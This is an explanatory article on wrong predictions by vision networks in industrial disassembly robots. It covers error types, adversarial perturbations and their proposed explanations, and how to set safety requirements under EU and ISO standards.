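# Wrong predictions in industrial robot vision: small image perturbations, error detection and mitigation

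## How an industrial robot uses a vision network, and how the network errs

Robot vision uses cameras and image-processing software to find objects so that a robot can handle them. Many industrial robots need little of it, because a fixture holds every part in the same place and the arm repeats a fixed path that an engineer has programmed. This does not work when parts arrive in unknown positions or in poor condition, as they do in repair and recycling. For these tasks, engineers increasingly rely on deep neural networks. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on example images. A vision network is a deep neural network that identifies objects in a camera image, locates them, or does both.

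Vision networks can be very accurate on images that resemble their training images. However, a change to the image that a person would hardly notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the network may give the wrong answer a high score. Because a robot moves based on that answer, engineers try to make the networks less sensitive to such changes. They also add error detectors, which flag a prediction as probably wrong, ideally before the arm has touched anything.

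### One image through a robot cell

The Danish Technological Institute is building a robot cell that replaces the screens of used laptops. The work is part of RoboSAPIENS, a European project on adaptable robots that runs until the end of 2027, according to the institute's *Industrial robots of the future must think for themselves* (2024). *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a UR10e, an arm designed to work near people, and an Intel RealSense depth camera, which records distance as well as colour. A network from the YOLO family finds the screws. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) names a Franka Emika Panda arm for the same project's laptop robot, but the vision problem is the same with either arm. The arm removes the screen frame,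 takes out the screws, lifts the screen off, fits a replacement and puts everything back, so removing and refitting the screws both depend on the screw network.

Take one image of a laptop with its frame off. The network returns a box around each screw it has found. In a typical system, the software takes the centre of the box, at column $u$ and row $v$ of the image, and reads the distance $Z$ at that pixel from the depth camera. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), which concerns an apple-picking robot, writes out the standard conversion from there to a point in space:

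$$X = \frac{(u - c_x)\,Z}{f_x}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,Z}{f_y}$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the pixel where the camera's optical axis meets the image, and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a laptop 300 mm away (illustrative values), one pixel corresponds to 0.5 mm, so a box ten pixels too far to the right puts the target 5 mm off.

That point is still in the camera's coordinates and must be converted to the arm's. If the camera is fixed, the conversion is one rotation and one shift, which engineers measure by calibration. If the camera is mounted on the arm, as in the assembly robot of *CoViLLM* (2026), calibration gives the camera's position relative to the end of the arm, and the controller supplies the position of that end as the arm moves. The controller then calculates the joint angles that bring the tool to the target, and drives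 the motors.

The accuracy required depends on the job. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (Ishikura, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) describes a Panasonic robot that unscrews the housings of discarded air conditioners. Its screwdriver must arrive within ±0.75 mm of its target anywhere in a workspace 900 mm wide. The designers allow about ±0.4 mm of error from the vision system and ±0.35 mm from the arm. A single rotation and shift could not convert camera positions to arm positions accurately enough, because lens distortion and the sagging of the arm vary across the workspace. The robot therefore visited 2,736 grid points during set-up and now interpolates between them.

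Other designers have the robot take a second look instead. The battery-dismantling robot in *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wrist camera to correct its aim just before each precise action, and locates battery cells with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.4 mm. After that correction, the arm moves without checking further images.

All the steps after the network are geometric calculations. They process a wrong box the same way as a correct one, so the arm moves to the wrong place with no loss of precision.

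### Labels, boxes and confidence

The simplest vision network is a classifier, which assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The institute's screw images carry three labels: *screw*, *noscrew* (a non-screw object) and *holder*. A classifier for these would end by computing one raw number $z_i$ per label. The softmax function turns the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

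Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for *screw*, 2 for *noscrew* and 1 for *holder*. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts *screw* with a confidence of 0.84. Confidence is the score between 0 and 1 that a network assigns to its prediction. The formula does not guarantee that this score is the probability of being right, since it makes the three scores add up to 1 for any image, even a photograph of a cat.

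The laptop cell also needs positions, so it uses an object detector, a network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence. Recent YOLO versions score each label separately with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the scores for one box need not add up to 1. The software then discards boxes below a confidence threshold. Where boxes with the same label overlap heavily, it normally keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

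Testers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The Panasonic robot has only about 34 by 34 pixels per screw. If a predicted box of that size sits 11 pixels to one side of the true one, the boxes share 23 × 34 = 782 pixels and together cover 1,156 + 1,156 − 782 = 1,530, so the IoU is 0.51.

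Is that good enough? Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, a study of test images for robot software that includes the laptop cell's screw network, treat two boxes with the same label as a match when their IoU exceeds 0.5, which is common practice. Our shifted box passes. But two pixels correspond to 0.4 mm in the Panasonic robot, so the box is 2.2 mm off, about three times what the screwdriver can tolerate. A box can be correct by the usual rule and useless for the task. (The Panasonic software gets round this by locating the screw head and its cross-shaped slot in a separate step.)

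### Four kinds of error and what the arm does

Isaku and colleagues sort the screw network's failures into four types, all of which they managed to provoke.

The network may miss an object, such as a screw. The screw then stays in, nothing prompts the software to stop, and the arm may go on to lift a screen that is still fastened. Isaku and colleagues list unfinished work, extra human intervention and damaged components among the consequences of faulty screw detection. According to the Danish Technological Institute's *Robots with AI-powered eyes give new life to used electronics* (2025), the robot can carry on when a laptop arrives with some of its screws missing. This is sensible for used machines, but the network's output alone doesn't distinguish an overlooked screw from an absent one.

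The effect of a wrong label on a well-placed bounding box depends on the direction of the mistake. If the network labels a screw *noscrew*, the arm skips it, just as it would if the network had missed the screw entirely. If the network labels some other object *screw*, the arm lowers a turning screwdriver onto something that can't be unscrewed.

If the predicted box is in the wrong place, the arm moves toward a real screw but lands beside it. Tool design can compensate for some of this error. The Panasonic screwdriver, for example, has springs and a conical guide that funnel the screw head into position. If the error is too large for these aids, the bit hits the casing. The institute's robot for removing stickers from laptops faces a similar risk, and *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (2024) lists damage to the laptop's surface as a possible result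 of faulty detection.

Finally, the network may give conflicting answers by drawing several boxes on one object with different labels, positions or confidences. The arm's response then depends on a programmed rule. In *A System for Robotic Extraction of Fasteners* (2025), a screw-removing robot at the University of Rhode Island treats any new detection within a band of typically 5 to 15 mm around an earlier one as the same screw, and overwrites the earlier detection. This keeps the arm from visiting one screw twice, but it does not establish which detection was right. A more cautious designer might add a reject option, which lets the system decline to answer.

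The four types are based on real objects, so none is specifically for a box drawn around nothing. Lu and colleagues, who compare altered versions of a network with the original, use the word *ghost* for a box that only the altered version produces. On the Panasonic line, a falsely detected screw sends the arm towards an area with no screw, which wastes time and, as Ishikura and colleagues point out, affects safety.

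### Measuring a change to the image

A perturbation is a change to the input image, whether random, natural or chosen by an attacker. To compare perturbations one has to measure them, and the usual way is to treat the image as a long list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, and to apply a norm to the list of differences $\delta$ between the new image and the old:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

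The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and it grows with the number of values that change. A perturbation budget is the largest change that a test allows, and researchers often set it at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs rescale these to the range from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows a change of up to eight steps. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Every value in the image may change by this much at once, up or down, and a person would struggle to see the difference.

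The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds 1,228,800 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 35. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 for both norms. A claim that a network withstands "small" perturbations therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

Isaku and colleagues measure size differently because they want perturbations that are closer to a patch of odd light or a worn surface. They use a soft-edged coloured blotch, 8 to 80 pixels in radius, that changes each colour value by at most 48 out of 255. Its size is the fraction of the image it touches multiplied by its strength, which is the 95th percentile of the change inside the blotch divided by 48. A blotch that touches 2% of the image at half strength has a size of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. At full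 strength, it can change a colour value six times as much as an 8/255 budget would allow, but it leaves most of the image unchanged.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a limit called the budget, so that the network's prediction is wrong. To change individual values in an image, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch doesn't require this access because it is a printed pattern placed in the scene. Its budget is usually an area, within which any colours are allowed. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate which changes to the image do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker must work without the parameters, for example by submitting images and observing the outputs. The blotch search uses the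 black-box approach.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors are ordinary mistakes on normal images. Ishikura and colleagues tested their screw finder on a purpose-built gauge the size of an air conditioner, with small tilts and rotations, and it found 3,064 of 3,070 screws with no false alarms. They reported no special cause for the six misses. A large enough sample of normal images will reveal the rate of such errors.

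That rate is a poor guide to performance under changed conditions. When the Panasonic robot moved on to 120 units from a recycling plant, the researchers excluded 28 as beyond the system's abilities, some because cobwebs or mud covered the screw slots, others because of seized screws or bent housings. The robot dismantled 72 of the remaining 92, which is the 78% they report, or 60% of all 120. A developer of the laptop cell told TNW, in *How robotics could turn e-waste into a tech goldmine*, that even a different colour of screw could require new training. The institute therefore keeps two sets of test images for the screw network, 25 taken in standard lighting and 125 over- or underexposed, but error rates measured on them apply only to the conditions photographed.

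Errors caused by an attacker have no natural rate, because the attacker chooses inputs that make the network fail. Even if the network answers correctly on a thousand random perturbations, another perturbation may still fool it. It is unclear whether anyone would attack a laptop-repair robot, but its work cell does take in objects from strangers, including any stickers on them.

The blotch search belongs partly to each of these categories. Isaku and colleagues have lighting and wear in mind, not sabotage, but their program searches for the position, size and colour that make the network fail, as an attacker would. The failures it finds show what can go wrong, but not how often such a blotch would appear in normal operation.

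### Robots that output movements instead of labels

Some newer robots do without the boxes. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, such as joint velocities. Industry is still some way from relying on them. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, rated 324 general-purpose robot models, a class that includes vision-language-action models, against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction. (A language model helped with the rating, which the researchers validated against expert judgements.)

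Without a label, errors are harder to catch, because there is no box to check for overlap with the correct one and no confidence attached to the word *screw*. There may also be no single right movement to compare with, since many different movements will bring a screwdriver to the same screw. Each movement changes what the camera records next, so a small early error may correct itself or grow. An error detector for such a robot has to judge the movement, its result, or numbers from inside the model.

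## Why a small change to the image changes the answer

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took classifiers that did well on ordinary test images and ran a computer search for perturbations that would make them answer wrongly. They could change the predicted label almost at will, with changes too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that an image built to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training images. The cause was therefore very unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

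Researchers have since proposed many explanations, but none is generally accepted, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The experiments behind the main explanations used classifiers and standard collections of photographs or handwritten digits, not industrial robots. The arithmetic should also apply to the object detector in a robot cell, which computes the positions and confidences of its boxes with the same kinds of sums, but the measured percentages may differ.

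### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small image changes can cause wrong predictions because of linearity, since even a purely linear score is easy to fool if it has enough inputs. Early guesses had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which might make their output change sharply between neighbouring images.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let a very simple classifier multiply each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results. If the total is positive the classifier predicts *screw*, and if it is negative, *noscrew*. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the total by

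$$\Delta s = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001 (illustrative values) and the perturbation moves every pixel value up or down by 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the products have the same sign. The score then changes by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 = 4.7. If the directions are random, most of the products cancel, and the typical change is √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 = 0.012. Both perturbations have the same size in either norm, but the aligned one moves the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far.

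If the score started at 2, the logistic function turns it into a confidence of 0.88 in *screw*. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to −2.7, giving a confidence of 0.94 in *noscrew*. A random perturbation would need more than 160 times its typical effect to change the answer, so an engineer who tests with random noise gets no warning. The ratio of the aligned effect to the typical random effect grows with image size and is about 1,100 at 640 by 640 pixels.

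Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear in the neighbourhood of one image. They calculated the gradient, which lists how strongly the network's error measure $J$ responds to each input value, and moved every value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

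$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y$ for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That budget is about eight times 8/255, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

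Other results also fit the linear argument. Training the deeper network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, as one would expect if random changes cancel out. Its error rate under attack was still 86.2% at best. Averaging the answers of twelve networks didn't help much either, since an attack aimed at the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

By the same argument, one altered image can fool different networks because its effect depends on the direction of the change, not the exact point it reaches. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so they share harmful directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running images that had fooled a deep network through two simpler ones. When the deep network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function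 (RBF) network, the figure was 54.3%. An RBF network is far from linear because it responds to how close an input is to a stored point.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper variants that resisted attack had high error rates even on their training images.

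The linear argument is incomplete. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks which take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each, are more effective than a single step along the gradient. If networks were nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget, a single step would be close to the best possible attack, so curvature must matter too. The linear argument also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a network would put weight on patterns that a person would ignore.

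### Networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's weights are random and it has learned nothing from any image, so any sensitivity to small image changes must come from its construction.

A single linear score with random weights illustrates how small a change can be enough to change the answer. In a space with many dimensions $d$, a random weight vector $w$ is almost perpendicular to any given image $x$, so the score is small, typically about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. A step of length $\ell$ along $w$ changes the score by $\|w\|\ell$, so a step of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to change its sign, and with it the answer. For our 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the length of the image vector, or 0.26%.

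Mathematicians had already proved similar results for random fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Many vision networks are convolutional instead, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole image. A 2025 proof covered convolutional networks, but it used a larger perturbation than necessary and gave no method for finding it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a smaller perturbation is enough and that a single gradient step can find it. For a fixed input and randomly drawn weights, this step flips a two-way answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the shortest possible.

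Their proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds for most draws of the weights:

- The output is small. Its magnitude is at most some constant $a$, however large the image.
- The gradient is large. Its length is at least some constant $C$.
- The gradient is stable. Anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, it differs from its starting value by at most $C/3$.

Now follow the gradient towards zero output for a distance of $2a/C$. The slope is never less than $C - C/3 = 2C/3$, so the output changes by at least

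$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

That is more than $a$, so an output that started within $a$ of zero must cross zero. This argument is for a path that keeps following the gradient; the proof for one straight step is more technical. The distance $2a/C$ doesn't grow with the image, while the length of the image vector does, so the relative size of the perturbation shrinks as images get larger. The stable gradient means that a random network is almost linear close to an image, which proves the assumption behind the linear argument for these networks.

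The theorem covers networks with untrained weights, whereas industrial robots use trained networks. It also assumes that the depth stays constant as the image grows and that the width does not increase too much from one layer to the next. The activation function, the simple non-linear step after each layer, must be smooth. This excludes ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that their result extends to it. "Of order" also leaves out a constant that depends on the network, so the 0.26% is useful as a guide to how the perturbation scales but unsuitable for a specification.

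If a network is already sensitive to small image changes before training starts, the question is why training on thousands of images doesn't remove that sensitivity.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ordinary training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so a network will come to rely on any pattern that helps to predict the label, visible to people or not. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built an explanation on this. A feature, in their sense, is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from the image. With two labels coded as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

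$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

As an invented example, suppose that screws in the training photographs carry a faint, regular glint two brightness steps above average, and that other parts are two steps below average in the same pattern. If $f(x)$ measures this difference from the average, and the label $y$ is +1 for screws and −1 for other parts, then $y \cdot f(x)$ is 2 and the glint predicts the label. An attacker who may change each brightness value by eight steps can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ to −6 for a screw. The glint is therefore a useful but non-robust feature, and a network that relies on it will be accurate in the test hall but easy to fool.

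In their key experiment, they took a training image, say a dog, and picked another label at random, say *cat*. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted *cat*, then stored it with that label. They did this to the whole training set, whose labels would then have looked nonsensical to a person. A new network trained on these images alone did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels. Since what people could see in the training images had nothing to do with the labels, the new network must have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations.

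In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network hardened by adversarial training (training on images perturbed to fool it). An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images was fairly robust without any special training.

The explanation also accounts for images that fool several networks, because networks trained on similar data will find similar non-robust features. But it doesn't cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that it did. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and distinguishes them from perturbations that add or remove predictive features.

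Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a sharper criticism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that if non-robust features carried real information about cats, other ways of training should be able to use them too. They built datasets that held only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on each. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels reached 88% of the accuracy from natural images when it used robust features and 65% when it used non-robust ones. Diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images, reached 86% with robust features but only 14% with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had limited robustness against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and this finding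 weakens the companion experiment.

This dispute matters less for a screw network, because engineers usually train such networks on labelled images, and non-robust features help in that kind of training. A network trained this way can depend on those features, whether one calls them information or shortcuts.

### More features than dimensions

Related work studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Changing one feature then disturbs others.

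For example, suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that the arrows $A$, $B$ and $C$ add up to zero. Reducing $B$ and $C$ by one unit each then produces the same internal state as raising $A$ by one unit. An attacker can therefore make the network register $A$ without changing anything in the image that normally produces it. With thousands of features, the attacker can get the same result by slightly changing many unrelated ones. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, this would explain why adversarial perturbations usually look like noise.

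*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports the expected geometry in classifiers for four datasets of small images. It claims that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On average, the dropped features had interfered with others more than the remaining ones had.

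### How much of image space belongs to a class

Salvatore and colleagues considered the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a given class with a confidence above 0.9. They asked how much of the space of possible images this set occupies. For CIFAR-10, each image is a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions.

To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the confidence passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio

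$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, since nearly all the spread lies in one direction. For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the natural images of a class it was about 10. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

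Strictly speaking, the set always has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction to an image with a confidence of 0.95 keeps the confidence above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how many of those directions the set is wide in.

Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model to show why width should matter. Replace the set with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

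$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With $D$ = 3,072 it is 509 for $d$ = 20 but only 2 for $d$ = 3,060. With the radii they chose, Salvatore and colleagues put the whole squared distance at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

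A CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3,072 × (8/255)² = 3.0, far less than 50. The ellipsoid model therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish that an attack within that budget would succeed.

The evidence from real networks is stronger. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on how much the image may change. The more robust the network, the fewer wide directions its sets had, and the further those sets lay from random points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, well above the 10 of natural images. The trend also appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where an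 ordinary network's sets filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, a network that matches images to text, the set of images matching a string of random letters was as large as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

The correlation doesn't show whether the large set causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training dominates robustness rankings, and it could shrink the sets and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. None of the 18 networks was trained to change the dimension directly. A better test would be to shrink the sets by another method and check whether the network becomes harder to fool.

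The sampling method may also exaggerate the pattern. If the set lies close to the starting noise, the samples are still mostly noise, which spreads out in all 3,072 directions. A short distance therefore more or less guarantees a high participation ratio, so the two measurements are not independent tests. The confidence threshold of 0.9 may also select a narrower set for robust networks than for ordinary ones, because robust networks typically give correctly classified images a confidence of only 0.6 to 0.7.

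### Robust networks that still disagree with people

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks won't become fully robust until the sets of images they classify confidently shrink towards those that people classify confidently. For a few classes in their most robust networks, the random samples even began to look like horses, dogs and deer. This could suggest that a more robust network classifies more like a person.

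Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found little support for that conclusion. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. One might label an image *lion* and the other *race car*. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

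These scores have to average 50% because the two classifiers disagree on every image, so whenever one matches the person's choice, the other doesn't. A single classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation, a classifier whose predictions matched people's judgments scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, but none of the four came close to that.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with viewers significantly more often.

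This is compatible with the argument about dimensions, since Salvatore and colleagues also found that even the most robust networks remain far from human perception. But it counts against using robust accuracy as a stand-in for sound judgment. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small perturbation budget around natural images and leaves the class boundaries unconstrained everywhere else. Their test images were odd hybrids from eight classes, and all the classifiers were hardened in the same way, but a corroded screw or an unfamiliar clip can also lie well outside the budget around any training image.

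### Which explanations fit together, and where fooled images land

Most of these explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the problem. The linear argument and the random-network theorem show how small changes can add up to a large one. Non-robust features help explain why training leaves some of the harmful directions in place, and superposition describes how those features might interfere inside the network. The wide sets of images that the network classifies confidently could be the geometric result of these effects.

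A random network has seen no data, so predictive patterns in the data can't be the only source of sensitivity. Salvatore and colleagues doubt that non-robust features alone could explain their results, because robust networks shrink the whole set instead of just ignoring particular features. But ignoring a large number of features might well shrink the set too, and existing experiments don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

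The explanations matter for error detection mainly because they imply where a fooled image lies relative to the training data. A distance check might catch an image that lies far from all the training data, but it would accept one that lies among the images of another class. Distances between raw pixels don't help, because the perturbation budget keeps the perturbed image close to the original. The check has to compare activations inside the network, usually from its later layers.

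On the linear account, an aligned perturbation keeps raising the score for as long as the attacker continues, so a strong attack may push the image past the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues found that ordinary networks are confident even on inputs far from their training data. When they fed pure random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned a digit with a score above 0.5 to 98% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those answers. The RBF network accepted none of the noise images. This favours a distance check over the network's own confidence, though an attacker can also stop before overshooting.

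If the perturbation works through non-robust features, the error is likely to be harder to detect. The image then contains the patterns that the network normally uses to recognise the other class, so its activations in the later layers should resemble those of that class. Adversarial bugs don't add such patterns and might produce more unusual activations. Under superposition, the crowded layer can have the same activations as it would for a genuine member of the other class, as in the example with three arrows. Any trace of the perturbation would then have to come from earlier layers or from the many other features that changed slightly.

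The work on dimensions suggests a mixed answer to whether adversarial images can be detected. An adversarial image lies inside the network's own set for the wrong class, so high confidence can't be used to rule one out. But that set is vastly wider than the set of real images of the class, and most of it is far from any of them. Salvatore and colleagues cite 2018 work that used the local dimension around an image to tell adversarial from ordinary inputs. They also cite a 2019 study that found adversarial examples among natural images, where a test for unnatural inputs would miss them. Researchers therefore need to measure where adversarial images lie for each network and attack, as some have done with images from the iCub humanoid robot. The result may differ between a printed patch and a faint change to every pixel.

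## Deciding which errors must be caught, and how reliably

Engineers should write a requirement before they choose an error detector, because otherwise they tend to test whichever errors are easy to produce. The requirement specifies each error, what the arm could do as a result, who might try to cause it, and how often it is allowed to happen. Deliberate attacks have no natural rate, so for these the requirement has to set a limit on what the attacker can do instead of a frequency.

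### Ranking errors by consequence

A wrong prediction can waste time, damage a part or injure someone. In the laptop cell, a missed screw only wastes time if the arm stops when the screen resists, but the screen may crack if the arm keeps pulling. A misplaced box can hurt someone only if they are within reach.

The ranking of errors therefore depends on the robot cell as well as the network, and an engineer can often make an error less serious without retraining the network. With a limit on the lifting force, an error that would have cracked a screen only causes a delay. A fence removes most of the ways a misplaced box could injure someone.

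The European Union's Machinery Regulation prescribes much the same procedure. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of an injury. The manufacturer must then remove the hazards by design if possible, add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and training. The regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, so the operator of the cell has to set the limit for product damage, such as a scratched laptop, on commercial grounds.

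### Who might be trying to cause an error

If there is no attacker, the threats are dirt, glare, worn parts and unfamiliar objects. Engineers can photograph these conditions and estimate an error rate for each.

An attacker who can place an object in the camera's view doesn't need access to the robot's computer. They don't even need access to the building if the object is a sticker on a used laptop that arrives there. If they don't have a copy of the neural network, they can design the pattern on the sticker using a similar network.

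Someone with the model file can prepare a white-box attack but still has to get the pattern in front of the camera. An attacker without the file may easily find a close substitute, because many teams start from network parameters that anyone can download.

An attacker with access to the camera network can change images before they reach the vision network. If the attacker also has the model file, they can add the faint, whole-image perturbations that researchers usually study. They may not need to, because replaying yesterday's picture of an empty bench would also mislead the arm. An error detector that examines one image at a time would not flag the replayed picture, since it is a genuine photograph. Authenticating the camera's data is therefore a better defence against this attacker than hardening the vision network.

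These positions run roughly from weakest to strongest, and an attacker may hold several at once. The requirement should state which ones the cell must withstand. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must protect software and data that are critical to compliance against accidental or intentional corruption. This would cover the model file and the camera data if the machine's safety depends on them, but a sticker corrupts neither. Control systems must also withstand external influences, where appropriate to the risks, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer therefore has to judge whether a sticker attack is foreseeable and whether it could endanger anyone.

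The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, also covers attacks. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 now includes cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety.

### Keeping people safe when the network is wrong

A safety function is something the control system does to protect people, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. It should not depend on a network that nobody has shown to be reliable enough. The network can choose which screw to remove, while a gate switch or a laser scanner with a known failure rate determines whether the arm may move.

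ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three arrangements (ISO, 2024). Engineers can use AI inside a safety function, use non-AI safety functions to guard equipment that AI controls, or use AI to design safety functions. The gate switch is an example of the second arrangement, which lets a robot use a vision network without relying on it to protect people.

TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 covers the same three arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026, according to ISO's project record. The proposal for the series, published by the British standards body BSI, also covers in general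 terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

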